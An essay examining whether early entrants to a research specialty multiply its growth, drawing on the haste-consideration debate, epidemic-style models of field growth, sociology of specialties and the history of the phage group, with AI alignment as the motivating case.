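# How new research specialties recruit, and whether early entrants multiply the growth of AI alignment

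## What it means for a researcher to multiply a field

A new research field usually begins with a handful of people and, if it lasts, grows to hundreds or thousands. Someone who joins while it is small contributes their own work, and perhaps the work of everyone they bring in (students, co-authors, colleagues they persuade to join). Those people then bring in others. Counted this way, an early entrant's contribution could be many times what one person achieves in a career. It is harder to say how much of that total the early entrant caused, because fields also grow for reasons that have little to do with any one member, such as new money or a problem that suddenly looks urgent.

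AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in 1960, but it had hardly any dedicated researchers until the early 2000s, when a few people gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the small institute he had co-founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Machine-learning researchers at universities and companies began working on it in larger numbers in about 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published. The field's funders now use the multiplier argument to urge people to work on recruiting, as Asya Bergal does in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

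### Specialties and the people who enter them

A "field" can mean a research specialty or a whole discipline. A specialty is a group of researchers who work on shared problems, read one another and train newcomers. It is smaller than a discipline such as chemistry, which has its own university departments and learned societies. *An introduction to modeling science* (Börner, Boyack and colleagues) gives rough sizes. About ten people working on a common problem make up a research community, which publishes 10 to 15 articles a year. A specialty contains tens of these communities and produces hundreds of articles a year, which implies a few hundred active people. One energetic recruiter could plausibly have a noticeable effect on the size of a group that small, but not on a discipline of fifty thousand.

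There is no standard head count at which a specialty begins, so no fixed number makes an entrant "early". To find when fields begin, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied co-authorship in nine fields, linking any two authors who had written a paper together. At first each network consisted of small separate clusters. In nearly all the fields, the number of links then grew faster than the number of authors (in quantum computing, doubling the authors multiplied the links by about 2.3), and at some point most of the clusters joined into one. Bettencourt and Kaiser took this as the sign that a field has shared questions and methods. It happened at 61 authors in research on scrapie and prions, 171 in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science. By this measure, the thousandth author was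 early in sustainability science but not in quantum computing.

An inside recruit is a newcomer who enters through someone already in the field, for example as a student or co-author. An outside entrant arrives without a visible tie to anyone there. These labels describe ties and don't establish why someone entered the field. A student who chose the subject at sixteen and later looked for a supervisor is an inside recruit, though the supervisor did little to bring her in. Someone with no ties to the field who changed careers because of a book is an outside entrant, even though the book's author prompted the move.

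### Gross and net multipliers

Suppose a mentor in a small specialty trains five students who all go on to do research in it. Three of them had already settled on the subject and would have found another supervisor. The mentor's gross multiplier, the number of later entrants who can be traced to her, is five. Her net multiplier, the number who would not have entered the specialty without her, is two.

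The gap widens with each generation. If every student trains five more, and the same three in five would have entered the field anyway, the third generation of the mentor's academic family tree has 125 people, but only eight of them would be missing if she had never entered the field.

A mentor's net multiplier can exceed the gross figure if she also wrote a textbook that drew in strangers whom nobody traces to her. It can be negative if she put off more people than she attracted. Net multipliers also don't add up to the size of the field. A student who needed both a persuasive teacher and a fellowship counts in full for each, which makes the sum too high. If either would have been enough, neither gets any credit, which makes the sum too low.

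A mentor's effect on a field is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the mentor. The careers charity 80,000 Hours aimed for a multiplier in the thousands by helping others choose their work. In a review of its own record, *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, the charity called all its estimates very uncertain because it is hard to know what would have happened if the charity had never existed.

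### Four conditions

*The haste consideration* (Wage 2012), an essay published by 80,000 Hours, is an early and very clear statement of the multiplier argument. It is about effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can by careful calculation, but the logic also applies to researchers. Wage compares two lives. In the first, you do nothing useful for two years and then spend the rest of your life doing good. In the second, you spend the two years persuading someone at least as effective as you to do good, and then do nothing more. The second life does at least as much good as the first, so two years of recruiting can equal a lifetime of work.

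This follows only because Wage stipulates that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic and goes on to do at least as much good as the recruiter would have done. Neither is guaranteed for real recruits. A researcher has a large net multiplier only if the recruits entered because of the researcher, stay in the field, do useful work, and did not leave or pass up work that was just as useful.

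Whether a recruiter has added people to a field depends partly on when you count. In a comment that Tomasik reproduces in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a cause that only four people would ever find interesting. A recruiter who convinces all four early rather than later has a net multiplier of four for a few years and of zero after that. Tomasik gives the example of a quantity that grows 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods, for a sum of 884. Starting one step ahead removes the 1 at the beginning and adds another 50 at the end. This raises the sum to 933, an increase of only 5.5 percent, even though the head start roughly doubles the quantity in each of the first few periods.

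Tomasik also applies the exponential version to the past. If a movement grew at 50 percent a year from 1975, and early work were worth more in that proportion, one person's year of work in 1975 would equal a year of work by 58 people in 1985 or by more than 190,000 people in 2005. He finds this hard to believe of almost anyone. He allows that the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, may have had an effect that large, but presumes that some such movement would have emerged without him, perhaps smaller or a few years later.

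Ryan Carey reached a similar view from experience. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, he reports that effective altruism grew by more than 50 percent a year around 2010 but only about 10 percent a year in 2018–2020. He concludes that earlier outreach mostly brings a movement to its full size sooner. Tomasik describes an exception. A year's head start matters a good deal if something important gets settled on a particular date while the field is still growing steeply. His example is the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, if it fixes in place whatever values it has at the time.

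How long recruits stay is easier to reason about. A recruit who leaves after four years of a possible forty counts as a tenth of a recruit. Tomasik thinks people should discount even their own future years for the chance that they lose interest. He cites Harvard psychologists who found that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change over the next decade.

Whether a recruit's work is useful depends on what the recruiter knew at the time, which in a young field is often not much. Carey complained that recruits' habits and attitudes hardened around the ideas that had first attracted them, so many would not follow when leaders changed their minds about priorities. A commenter replied that recruiting could still be better than working directly. If a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's effort, and only a quarter of the recruits later move to a cause ten times better,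 their half a year of effort is worth five years on the original cause, compared with the one year the recruiter would have worked directly. Carey accepted the point and said it had changed his thinking a lot. He still argued against recruiting as a way of coping with uncertainty, because in his experience few recruits do move, and because people who spend their time persuading others become more fixed in their own opinions.

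Enthusiasts for a field most easily forget the last condition, which concerns what the recruits would have done instead. If the mentor's two extra students would otherwise have done equally good work in the specialty next door, her specialty has grown without any gain to science as a whole. Recruiting also takes time from the recruiter's own work. Carey found that his best recruits were close friends from school and a local discussion group, and that his later efforts achieved less than his direct work. He roughly advised some students to spend a full-time month recruiting and others a year. Ord's comment adds that an organization that recruited people only to recruit more people would not grow much for long. He thought it would persuade better if it spent perhaps half its time on the work itself. Good research may therefore attract some recruits as a by-product, which makes the choice between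 research and recruiting less stark than Wage's two lives suggest.

### Size and make-up

An early entrant can also change what kind of field a specialty becomes. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few animals colonize an island and their descendants, however numerous, carry the founders' particular mix of genes. In a research specialty, a founder effect is a lasting influence of the first few members on its later membership, topics or habits.

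A founder can change a specialty's character without changing its size. A government might fund forty posts in a new specialty no matter who runs it. If the first director is a logician who hires other logicians, and they hire more, then thirty years later there will still be forty posts, but most of the people in them will prove theorems, whereas a different director would have left a staff of experimenters. Her net multiplier is zero, but her founder effect is large. Conversely, an administrator might persuade the government to fund eighty posts and leave the hiring to others, who choose the same sorts of people as before. That would double the size of the specialty without changing its character.

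Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, covered every publication in one problem area of sociology over twenty-five years. About a third of the area's innovations dated from its early stages, when only 5 percent of its authors had published. A founder effect would produce this pattern, but so would early entrants making the easiest discoveries, which other founders would have made in their place.

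### How sociologists describe the birth of a specialty

The best-known idea on this subject is the invisible college, which Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, described in 1963. According to the summary in *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012), Price said that scientists and papers had become too numerous for anyone to keep up with, so scientists formed unofficial groups of up to about a hundred. Members sent one another drafts and kept meeting at the same research centers and summer schools.

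For her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, the sociologist Diana Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, using questionnaires and publication records. Harvey quotes her as finding that in each area a few scientists had very important roles in recruiting and influencing the others. According to an earlier paper by Crane, a tie to even one of the highly productive scientists connected a less productive one to a large network of influence and communication. Crane thought this personal contact explained how areas grew. Areas rich in contact followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, while areas with little contact grew in a straight line.

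The evidence that recruiting by a field's members drives its fastest growth was thin. In a review quoted in Chubin (1985), *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom pointed out that straight lines or plain exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. He added that the poorly connected areas might be very young or very old, in which case their lack of contact would reflect their age and need not explain their slow growth. Other critics cited by Chubin argued that the curves depended on which papers the analyst counted. Crane later conceded much of this. In Crane (1989), *How Scientists Communicate*, she called her model "highly speculative" and noted that the studies behind it had looked at a single point in time, though she thought later work had mostly supported it.

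The same memoir includes a small example from Crane's own field, the sociology of specialties. Price held a conference in his Yale office for several researchers, including Crane and Nicholas Mullins, who later divided the life of a specialty into stages. By Crane's account, Price invited people who were already "beginning to work along these lines", so his net multiplier may have been much smaller than a family tree of the field, with him at the root, would suggest.

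In a later theory, recruiting is one of several causes. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new field or school of thought as something like a political movement, an organized and temporary effort to promote ideas that other scholars in the area contest. Muehlhauser (2014) lists their four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main trends in their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs and other resources, when it has places where members spend long periods with potential recruits, and when members present its ideas in terms of concerns other people already have. Only the proposition about places directly concerns recruiting by members. Resources may come from a funder who has never met the founders,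 and a prominent scholar's discontent can win over readers who never meet anyone in the movement.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies, the usual method in this line of work, cannot by themselves show which of these conditions matter in general. He also suspected that new fields come in waves, as protest movements do. His examples, which he called far from comprehensive, were social psychology and criminology, which took shape in the 1930s, and women's studies and African American studies, in which universities began creating degrees in the 1970s. If the pattern holds, some of the growth that a field's members credit to its founders is due to the decade in which they started.

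## How many recruits per researcher growth models imply

For about sixty years, researchers have tried to estimate how many newcomers each member of a field brings in by applying a method from epidemiology to the field's growth curve. The number of people in a field often follows the same S-shaped curve as the number of cases in an epidemic. Epidemiologists can use the curve of cases to calculate how many people each patient infects, and the same calculation on a curve of author counts gives the number of recruits per researcher. This estimate is correct only if people enter the field through contact with someone already in it.

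### The contagion model

*Generalization of Epidemic Theory* (Goffman and Newill, 1964) proposed that ideas spread through a population much as infections do. In the simplest version, people are susceptible to an idea, infected with it or recovered from it, and the susceptible catch it from the infected. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) describes the Goffman-Newill model as one in which scientists from an established field start work in one of its sub-fields. *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (Goffman and Newill, 1967) extended the theory to any process that transmits information within a population, human or not.

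Daley and Kendall soon objected to the analogy in *Epidemics and Rumours*. They pointed out that there are several ways to model the growth and decay of a rumor, and that even the broad pattern may differ from an epidemic's. In their own rumor model, people may stop passing on a story when they meet others who already know it, whereas flu patients recover no matter whom they meet. Research fields may also grow differently from epidemics, and an analyst who assumes the wrong mechanism can match a growth curve closely and still get the wrong number of recruits.

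Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, estimated recruits per researcher for six whole fields. Their model sorts everyone relevant to a field into four groups. Susceptible people (S) could take up the subject but have not yet met it. Exposed people (E) have met it and are learning it. Active researchers (I, for infected) publish on it and can teach others, and the last group (R, for recovered) has stopped publishing on it. N is the total of all four. People then move between the groups as follows:

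- Newcomers, such as new graduate students, join the susceptible group at a rate Λ.
- Each year β × I × S/N susceptible people become exposed. Each active researcher makes β contacts a year that would be enough to draw in a susceptible person, and S/N is the chance that the person contacted is in fact susceptible.
- Each year κ × E people finish learning and become active, so training lasts 1/κ years on average.
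- Each year γ × I active researchers stop, so a researcher stays active for 1/γ years on average.

The reproduction number R0 is the number of effective contacts a year multiplied by the number of years a researcher stays active, or R0 = β × 1/γ = β/γ. For research on bird flu, the estimates are 1.47 contacts a year and an active period of 1.7 years, which gives an R0 of about 2.4. A field can grow if its R0 is above 1. R0 describes a field at its beginning, when almost everyone is still susceptible. Once half the population has met the subject, half the contacts recruit no one and each researcher brings in only half of R0, which is why the growth curve eventually flattens.

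### The spread of Feynman diagrams

In *The power of a good idea* (2005), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues had first tried this kind of model on a single technique, the Feynman diagram. These line drawings help physicists keep track of the many terms in a calculation about particles. They make a good test because David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT and a co-author of the paper, had traced their early spread person by person.

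Richard Feynman presented his diagrams to a meeting of 28 theorists at an inn in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and nobody seemed able to follow him. According to Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the problem, had to keep asking for coaching. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had talked with Feynman for months and driven across the country with him, did the most to spread the diagrams. He worked out rules for using them and published the rules before Feynman had published anything on the subject. That fall Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he shared an office with 11 other junior theorists and taught them the method. They soon left for teaching jobs around the country and taught it to their own students.

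Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80 percent were still graduate students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams.

A family tree like this normally gives only a gross multiplier, but here there is also some evidence of what happened without a teacher. Entire departments with no link to the Princeton group did not use the diagrams, even years after detailed instructions were published. One of Dyson's first pupils advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change dissertation topic or drop out, because nobody in town could teach the method. Soviet physicists, cut off from their American colleagues by the Cold War, caught up with the American pace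 only after face-to-face visits resumed in the mid-1950s. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in the three countries they studied (the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union) in which a few physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from print alone.

Dyson therefore probably had a large net multiplier for the use of the diagrams, at least until textbooks made them easier to learn. He had much less effect on the number of physicists. American graduate enrollment in physics was already doubling about every six years, helped by government money. The people he taught at Princeton were physicists before they met him, and he mainly changed how they did their calculations.

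The contagion model fits the early counts of authors well, but the estimates of R0 depend heavily on which version of the model one chooses. Bettencourt and colleagues tried three. In the simplest, people start using the diagrams as soon as an active user persuades them. The second adds a training period. The third also adds skeptics, who draw people away from the idea. (There were real ones. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.)

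| Version of the model | R0, United States | R0, Japan | R0, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training period | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| Training period | 38 | 150 | 53 |
| Training period and skeptics | 18 | 75 | 19 |

Japan comes first in every version, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to how well its physicists organized after the war. The numbers themselves are much less reliable than that ranking. The American figure of 38 comes from about one effective contact a year over a forty-year active life, minus a small allowance for people who leave before they finish training. Forty years was the longest active life the fit allowed, and the American data covered only six years. Feynman and Dyson had both moved on to other subjects by 1953.

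R0 is the number of people someone would recruit over a whole active life if potential recruits never ran short, so it can exceed the number of people available. Japan's R0 is 150, but fewer than 120 people pass through the model in six years. In the same fit, Japan starts with about 42 people in all groups together and gains 12 a year.

### Estimates for six fields

The 2008 study used author counts from publication databases for six fields. Two are in theoretical physics: cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded exponentially, and cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the same period. Two are biomedical: H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. The other two are carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

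| Field | R0 | Effective contacts per year (β) | Years active (1/γ) | Years in training (1/κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 13.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| H5N1 influenza | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Prions | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Some of these values make sense. Training times of 1.4 to 5 years are about right for a doctoral student or postdoc. Contact rates are highest in the two purely theoretical fields, and Bettencourt and colleagues suggest this is because a pencil-and-paper method is easier to master than running a laboratory. Other values are hard to believe as descriptions of careers. In the model, the typical cosmic-string researcher trains for four years, publishes for seven months and recruits two or three people in those seven months.

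R0 is also a poor guide to how large a field becomes. By 2005, according to Bettencourt and Kaiser's later counts, 3,410 authors had published on inflation and 2,292 on cosmic strings, although inflation's R0 is about 25 times higher. Research on scrapie and prions, with the lowest R0 of the six fields, had 14,620 authors.

### Why R0 is not a net multiplier

In the model's equations, a susceptible person can become exposed only through contact with an active researcher, so every later entrant counts as recruited by someone already in the field. The equations leave out people who enter without such contact, for example after reading about the subject in a newspaper. This is the main reason the table doesn't show that one early researcher in inflation caused 64 others to enter the field.

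Many people may have come to bird flu research in roughly that way. The research started in earnest in 1997, when the first known human cases appeared in Hong Kong, and new, larger outbreaks a few years before the study brought great scientific and public interest. Bettencourt and colleagues describe the field as driven by a health emergency. Their model can represent an outbreak only as a change in the supply of susceptible people, and for H5N1 they set that supply at a constant 138 a year. The model therefore counts the faster growth that followed the outbreaks as recruiting by researchers, and the field gets an R0 of 2.4.

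Inflation's R0 of 64 has almost nothing to do with how fast the field grew. The number of authors rose in nearly a straight line for more than twenty years. The model can reproduce this if contacts are so frequent that researchers recruit almost everyone soon after they join the susceptible group. New entrants then arrive as fast as the supply of potential recruits grows, about 7 percent a year, and extra contacts make little difference. In the steady state these estimates imply, only about 3 percent of the population is susceptible at any time, so a researcher brings in about 1.8 people during an active life. Halving the contact rate would cut R0 to 32 but reduce the flow of new entrants by only about 3 percent. Bettencourt and colleagues note that the fit depends much more on the growth of the supply than on the contact rate.

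Quantum computing, by contrast, grew very slowly for more than twenty years after its first papers appeared in the late 1960s and 1970s, and then grew rapidly. To match this, the researchers set the supply of susceptible people to start growing in 1990. In the mid-1990s Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that would let a quantum computer beat an ordinary one at certain tasks, and the first experiments followed. The researchers say these discoveries opened the field to people with many kinds of expertise and changed how it recruited. They add that a longer training process, or a contact rate that changed over time, might also have fitted the curve. The R0 of 3.2 therefore doesn't show how much of the growth came from recruiting by earlier members and how much from the discoveries.

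Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that better data, such as doctoral thesis records, would help to show whether a field grows mainly because new potential recruits keep arriving or because its members convert a large group who were there from the start. They also mention that active researchers may increase the supply of potential recruits, for example by making a subject look attractive to undergraduates. The 2008 model treats that supply as independent of active researchers, so R0 could also err in the other direction and understate a researcher's true effect.

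The model by Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues has nine adjustable numbers, counting five rates and the starting sizes of the four groups, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. In slides for a talk on the work, also titled *The power of a good idea*, they quote a joke by the mathematician John von Neumann, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant".

Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009), in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, ran into a similar difficulty with only two. They studied how research on kinesin, a protein that moves along fibers inside cells, spread from biochemistry and cell biology across a map of 171 disciplines. The best fit to the total number of disciplines that had taken up the subject had an incubation period of 15.5 years, while the best fit to which disciplines had taken it up, and when, had an incubation period of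 4 years and a transmission rate a fifth as high. Fast transmission with a long incubation period produces much the same curve as slow transmission with a short one.

### What one extra early member adds

Models of how technologies spread often allow for both sources of growth. Vitanov and Ausloos list one in which people adopt an innovation either because they hear of it through the mass media or because someone they know passes it on. A very simple equation does the same for a research field:

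next year's size = (1 + r) × this year's size + outside entrants

In this equation, r is the average number of recruits per member in a year, minus the fraction of members who leave. For a net multiplier, recruits who would have come anyway count as outside entrants, even if they entered through a supervisor.

Suppose a field of 100 people grows by 21 percent a year, about the rate estimated for AI safety. If members cause all of the growth, r is 0.21, and one extra member at the start means 1.21 extra people after one year, 1.46 after two and 1.21¹⁰ = 6.7 after ten. If members cause only a third of the growth, r is 0.07 and outside entrants supply the other 14 percent. The extra member then means only 1.07¹⁰ = 2.0 extra people after ten years. Without the extra member, the field is the same size every year in both cases, reaching 673 people after ten years, so nobody could use the growth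 curve to tell which case is true.

| Share of the 21% growth that members cause | r | Extra people after 10 years | Extra people after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 6.7 | 45 |
| Two thirds | 0.14 | 3.7 | 14 |
| One third | 0.07 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures include the extra member, or whoever has taken that person's place. In the last row, members recruit just enough people to replace those who leave. A field can grow quickly even when r is negative if enough outsiders join. If each member recruits 0.05 people a year and a tenth of members leave each year, one extra member means only 0.6 extra people after ten years, however many outsiders arrive.

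This calculation assumes the extra member is average. Someone like Dyson would recruit far more people, and someone who puts people off would recruit fewer. It also treats the number of outside entrants as fixed. If outsiders come partly because the field is large enough to notice, some of them should be counted in r.

If a field grows 21 percent a year and its members cause all the growth, one extra person at the start adds 6.7 people in ten years, whether the field began with 10 members or 1,000. But the extra person moves a smaller field further ahead in time. A field of 11 is exactly half a year ahead of a field of 10, because growth of 21 percent a year is the same as 10 percent every six months, while a field of 1,001 is only about two days ahead of a field of 1,000. In general, a field of n with one extra person reaches every later size ln(1 + 1/n)/ln(1.21) years sooner.

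If members cause only a third of the growth, the head start shrinks as outsiders arrive. The field of 11 starts half a year ahead, but its lead falls to about eight weeks after ten years and 16 days after twenty.

If the field has a ceiling, as in Tomasik's example, an extra early member gives it only a head start. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 people and members cause all the growth. A field that starts with 11 people then reaches each size about half a year sooner than one that starts with 10, but both end up with 1,000. Over the whole history of the field, the head start adds up to about 500 extra years of work, or more than twelve forty-year careers. Someone who joins the same field when it already has 500 members adds only about ten years of work, because the newcomer soon fills a place that somebody else would have taken.

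### Testing the haste consideration

The haste consideration, which Wage set out in his 80,000 Hours essay, is an argument about r. If everyone made one convert in two years, as Wage thought most people could, and nobody left, the movement would double every two years without help from outsiders. At that rate, 41 percent a year, a movement of one person would grow to about a thousand in twenty years and about 33,000 in thirty.

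Wage also made a stronger claim, that a person's next two years of influencing others could plausibly be worth more than all the rest of their life. If someone recruits at a steady pace over a forty-year career, the early years add more people to the field by the end, because those recruits have had longer to bring in others. At Wage's 41 percent, the first two years account for half of the people added, so his claim is about right. With r at 0.21 they account for 32 percent, and with r at 0.07 for 14 percent. If members only replace themselves, the first two years account for 5 percent, the same as any other two.

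*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* gives growth rates that can be used in this calculation. Effective altruism at first grew fast enough to make Wage's assumption reasonable for the movement he could see. At the later rate of about 10 percent, the first two years of a career would account for only 18 percent of the total, even if members caused all of the growth. Carey reports a similar leveling off in AI safety. These rates are averages over members who mostly did other things, so a full-time recruiter might well have exceeded them, but for the faster growth to continue, that person's recruits would have had to exceed them too.

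Wage anticipated the objection that a reader could do more good over the rest of their life by convincing ten people than by convincing one now. He replied that the one convert is, by assumption, at least as good as the reader at improving the world, and so would convince ten people as well. The logic is sound, but the assumption becomes harder to meet as a movement grows. In the contagion model, the number of people anyone recruits depends on S/N, the share of people still susceptible. A convert as talented and hardworking as the recruiter will still bring in fewer people if the recruiter has already talked to most of those likely to be interested.

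His career advice depends on r in the same way. Wage warned that several years of study with no altruistic work should count as a major drawback of a career. If r is 41 percent a year, a four-year degree would have to make someone four times as effective at recruiting to be worth the delay. If r is 21 percent, it would have to make them about twice as effective, and if r is 7 percent, 1.31 times as effective.

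## Molecular biology and the phage group

When a field is small and its members leave letters and memoirs, historians can sometimes trace who recruited whom by following individual people. A growth curve cannot show this. A well-studied case is the phage group, a loose circle of scientists in the 1940s and 1950s who studied bacteriophages ("phages"), the viruses that infect bacteria. Several of them helped found molecular biology, which explains heredity and other cellular processes by the structure of large molecules such as DNA.

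### From two people to about fifty

Max Delbrück, the group's central figure, began as a theoretical physicist in Germany. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces his move into biology to the physicist Niels Bohr, who speculated that a scientist might be able to observe an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but never as both at once. Delbrück found this "intriguing and annoying at the same time" and decided to learn some biology. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study the genetics of fruit flies, but he could not get through the specialists' jargon. He then happened to miss a seminar on phages by Emory Ellis, a researcher there, and went to ask about it. Phages are about as simple as anything that reproduces. A phage infects a bacterium, which bursts half an hour later and releases a hundred or more copies.

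At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was working on phages in New York. Luria recalled 25 years later that they were "probably the only two people" who studied phages with the questions of molecular biology in mind. They spent the next summer experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. In 1943 they published evidence that bacteria become resistant to phages through random mutation rather than by adapting to contact with them. According to Hayes, that year they also won over Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis whose papers on phages had caught their attention. Delbrück joked that the group's nucleus consisted of two enemy aliens and "another misfit in society".

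Until 1944 most phage researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. After that, a newcomer who learned to handle the standard phages could build on everyone else's measurements.

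In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, which ran for 26 years in a row. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test that included multiplying and dividing large numbers. The students ranged from new PhDs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard, who took the course in 1947. Hayes reports that about 130 people attended the first ten courses and that at least 30 of them became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück was the principal instructor for only the first three years. Mark Adams of New York University took the course in its second year and then taught it nearly every summer, according to the front matter of his book *Bacteriophages*.

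Delbrück's success as a recruiter depended heavily on where he worked. He taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville from 1940 to 1947, where he had no biology students and recruited one person, A. H. Doermann, who had just finished a doctorate on the genetics of a bread mold. Caltech gave Delbrück a chair of biology at the end of 1946, and Hayes says that recruits came fast there. They included postdoctoral fellows such as Neville Symonds, who had worked on wave mechanics in Dublin, and established scientists who switched subjects, such as Jean Weigle, the head of the physics institute at the University of Geneva.

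The first phage meeting, which Delbrück held in Nashville in 1947, attracted eight people. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, wrote that "fifty or so stalwarts" gathered in 1952 at Royaumont, near Paris, for the first international phage symposium (quoted by the website History of Information). Growth from two people to fifty in eleven and a half years is about 32 percent a year. But the two counts measure different things, because Luria was counting people who shared his outlook, while the fifty had come to an international conference. Delbrück said that the phage group "wasn't much of a group", only people who told one another what they were doing, so nobody can say exactly who belonged to it.

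### Mullins's four stages

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) used the phage group to build a general account of how specialties form in four stages. He distinguished the stages by the ties between scientists, which Harvey lists as regular discussion of current research, co-authorship, apprenticeship (a teacher trains and sponsors a student) and colleagueship (two scientists work in the same laboratory).

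| Stage | Ties between members | How people join |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | Two or more established scientists see a problem in the same new way but may never have met | They change their own minds |
| Communication network | Pairs and threes keep in regular touch, and fewer people work alone | Scientists recruit one another and begin to take on students |
| Cluster | Three or more PhDs and some graduate students gather around key figures at one or a few institutions, and the group acquires a name | Mostly as students or colleagues of the key figures |
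| Specialty | Former students spread to other institutions, and members know only some of one another's work | Through regular training for posts that belong to the specialty |

In these terms, Delbrück and Luria were a paradigm group before they met. Letters, visits and summers at Cold Spring Harbor turned them and a few others into a network, and the Caltech laboratory of the late 1940s had most of the features of a cluster. Mullins thought a cluster's sense of excitement probably had to come from someone with Delbrück's "charismatic force of personality". Hayes quotes him with approval.

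If this is right, the number of people each member recruits changes a lot as the specialty develops. At the first stage nobody recruits anybody, and the founders are outside entrants. At the network stage, members mostly recruit existing scientists, which changes what those people work on but doesn't add to the number of scientists. At the cluster stage, members train students, some of whom might otherwise have left research. Once the specialty has its own posts and degree programs, these bring in newcomers even without effort from any particular member. The contagion models used a single contact rate for each field throughout, so they average over these differences.

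Mullins thought that, besides recruiting, a group needed a research program, a place to train students, an organizer and money, and that most groups lack some of these and have no effect on the course of science. Harvey complains that Mullins never analyzed how money and posts reach some scientists and not others, and that he supported the general model with only a few unsystematic examples. It is also hard to estimate a multiplier from his study because he studied a group already known to have succeeded. An equally charismatic organizer whose students all drifted away would have left no specialty to study.

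### From Luria to Watson, and onward

The group's most famous recruit was James Watson, who became Luria's doctoral student at Indiana University in 1947. Luria took him to Cold Spring Harbor in 1948, where he met Delbrück and the rest of the group. Watson spent time with the group at Caltech in 1949 and received his PhD in 1950. He then went to Copenhagen on a fellowship, which the funder cut short when he decided to leave for Cambridge. According to Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, a polio charity called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis gave him another fellowship because Delbrück backed him strongly. In Cambridge in 1953, he and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA.

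Watson, who had been Luria's doctoral student, later recruited others at Harvard. Walter Gilbert, a theoretical physicist there, began working with him on the chemistry of genes in 1960 and won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Mario Capecchi, one of Watson's doctoral students, won one in 2007.

It is much less clear how many of these people would have stayed out of the field if Luria had never left Italy. Watson already had a background in biology, and he said he was drawn to the field mainly by the "legendary figure" of Delbrück, whom he had read about in a book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. He might well have gone to Caltech without Luria. In 1952 he needed Delbrück's support again, and by then he also needed the polio charity's money. Luria, Delbrück, Schrödinger and the charity could each be credited with bringing Watson, and everyone he later trained, into molecular biology. Without Watson,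 the double helix would probably still have been discovered a little later, because Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins in London and Linus Pauling at Caltech were also working on the structure of DNA.

### Causes outside the group

The Rockefeller Foundation was paying for this kind of research before the phage group existed. In 1938, when Delbrück had barely begun to work on phages, the foundation's director of natural sciences, Warren Weaver, wrote that a new branch of science had begun, and called it molecular biology. According to Olby's *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990), Weaver was the first to use the term for a broad research program. He meant using delicate new physical instruments to study ever smaller details of the cell.

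The foundation also supported both founders before they met. It gave Delbrück the fellowship that took him to Bohr in 1931, and in 1937 it offered him another, for which he had not asked, that took him to Caltech. He had good reason to accept, because Nazi officials had judged him too politically immature to lecture at a German university. When the fellowship ended, the foundation paid half his salary at Vanderbilt so that he could spend half his time on biology. SNAC's *Luria, S. E. (Salvador Edward), 1912-1991* records that Luria held his first American post, at Columbia University, under the foundation's auspices. Both founders could therefore count as the foundation's recruits.

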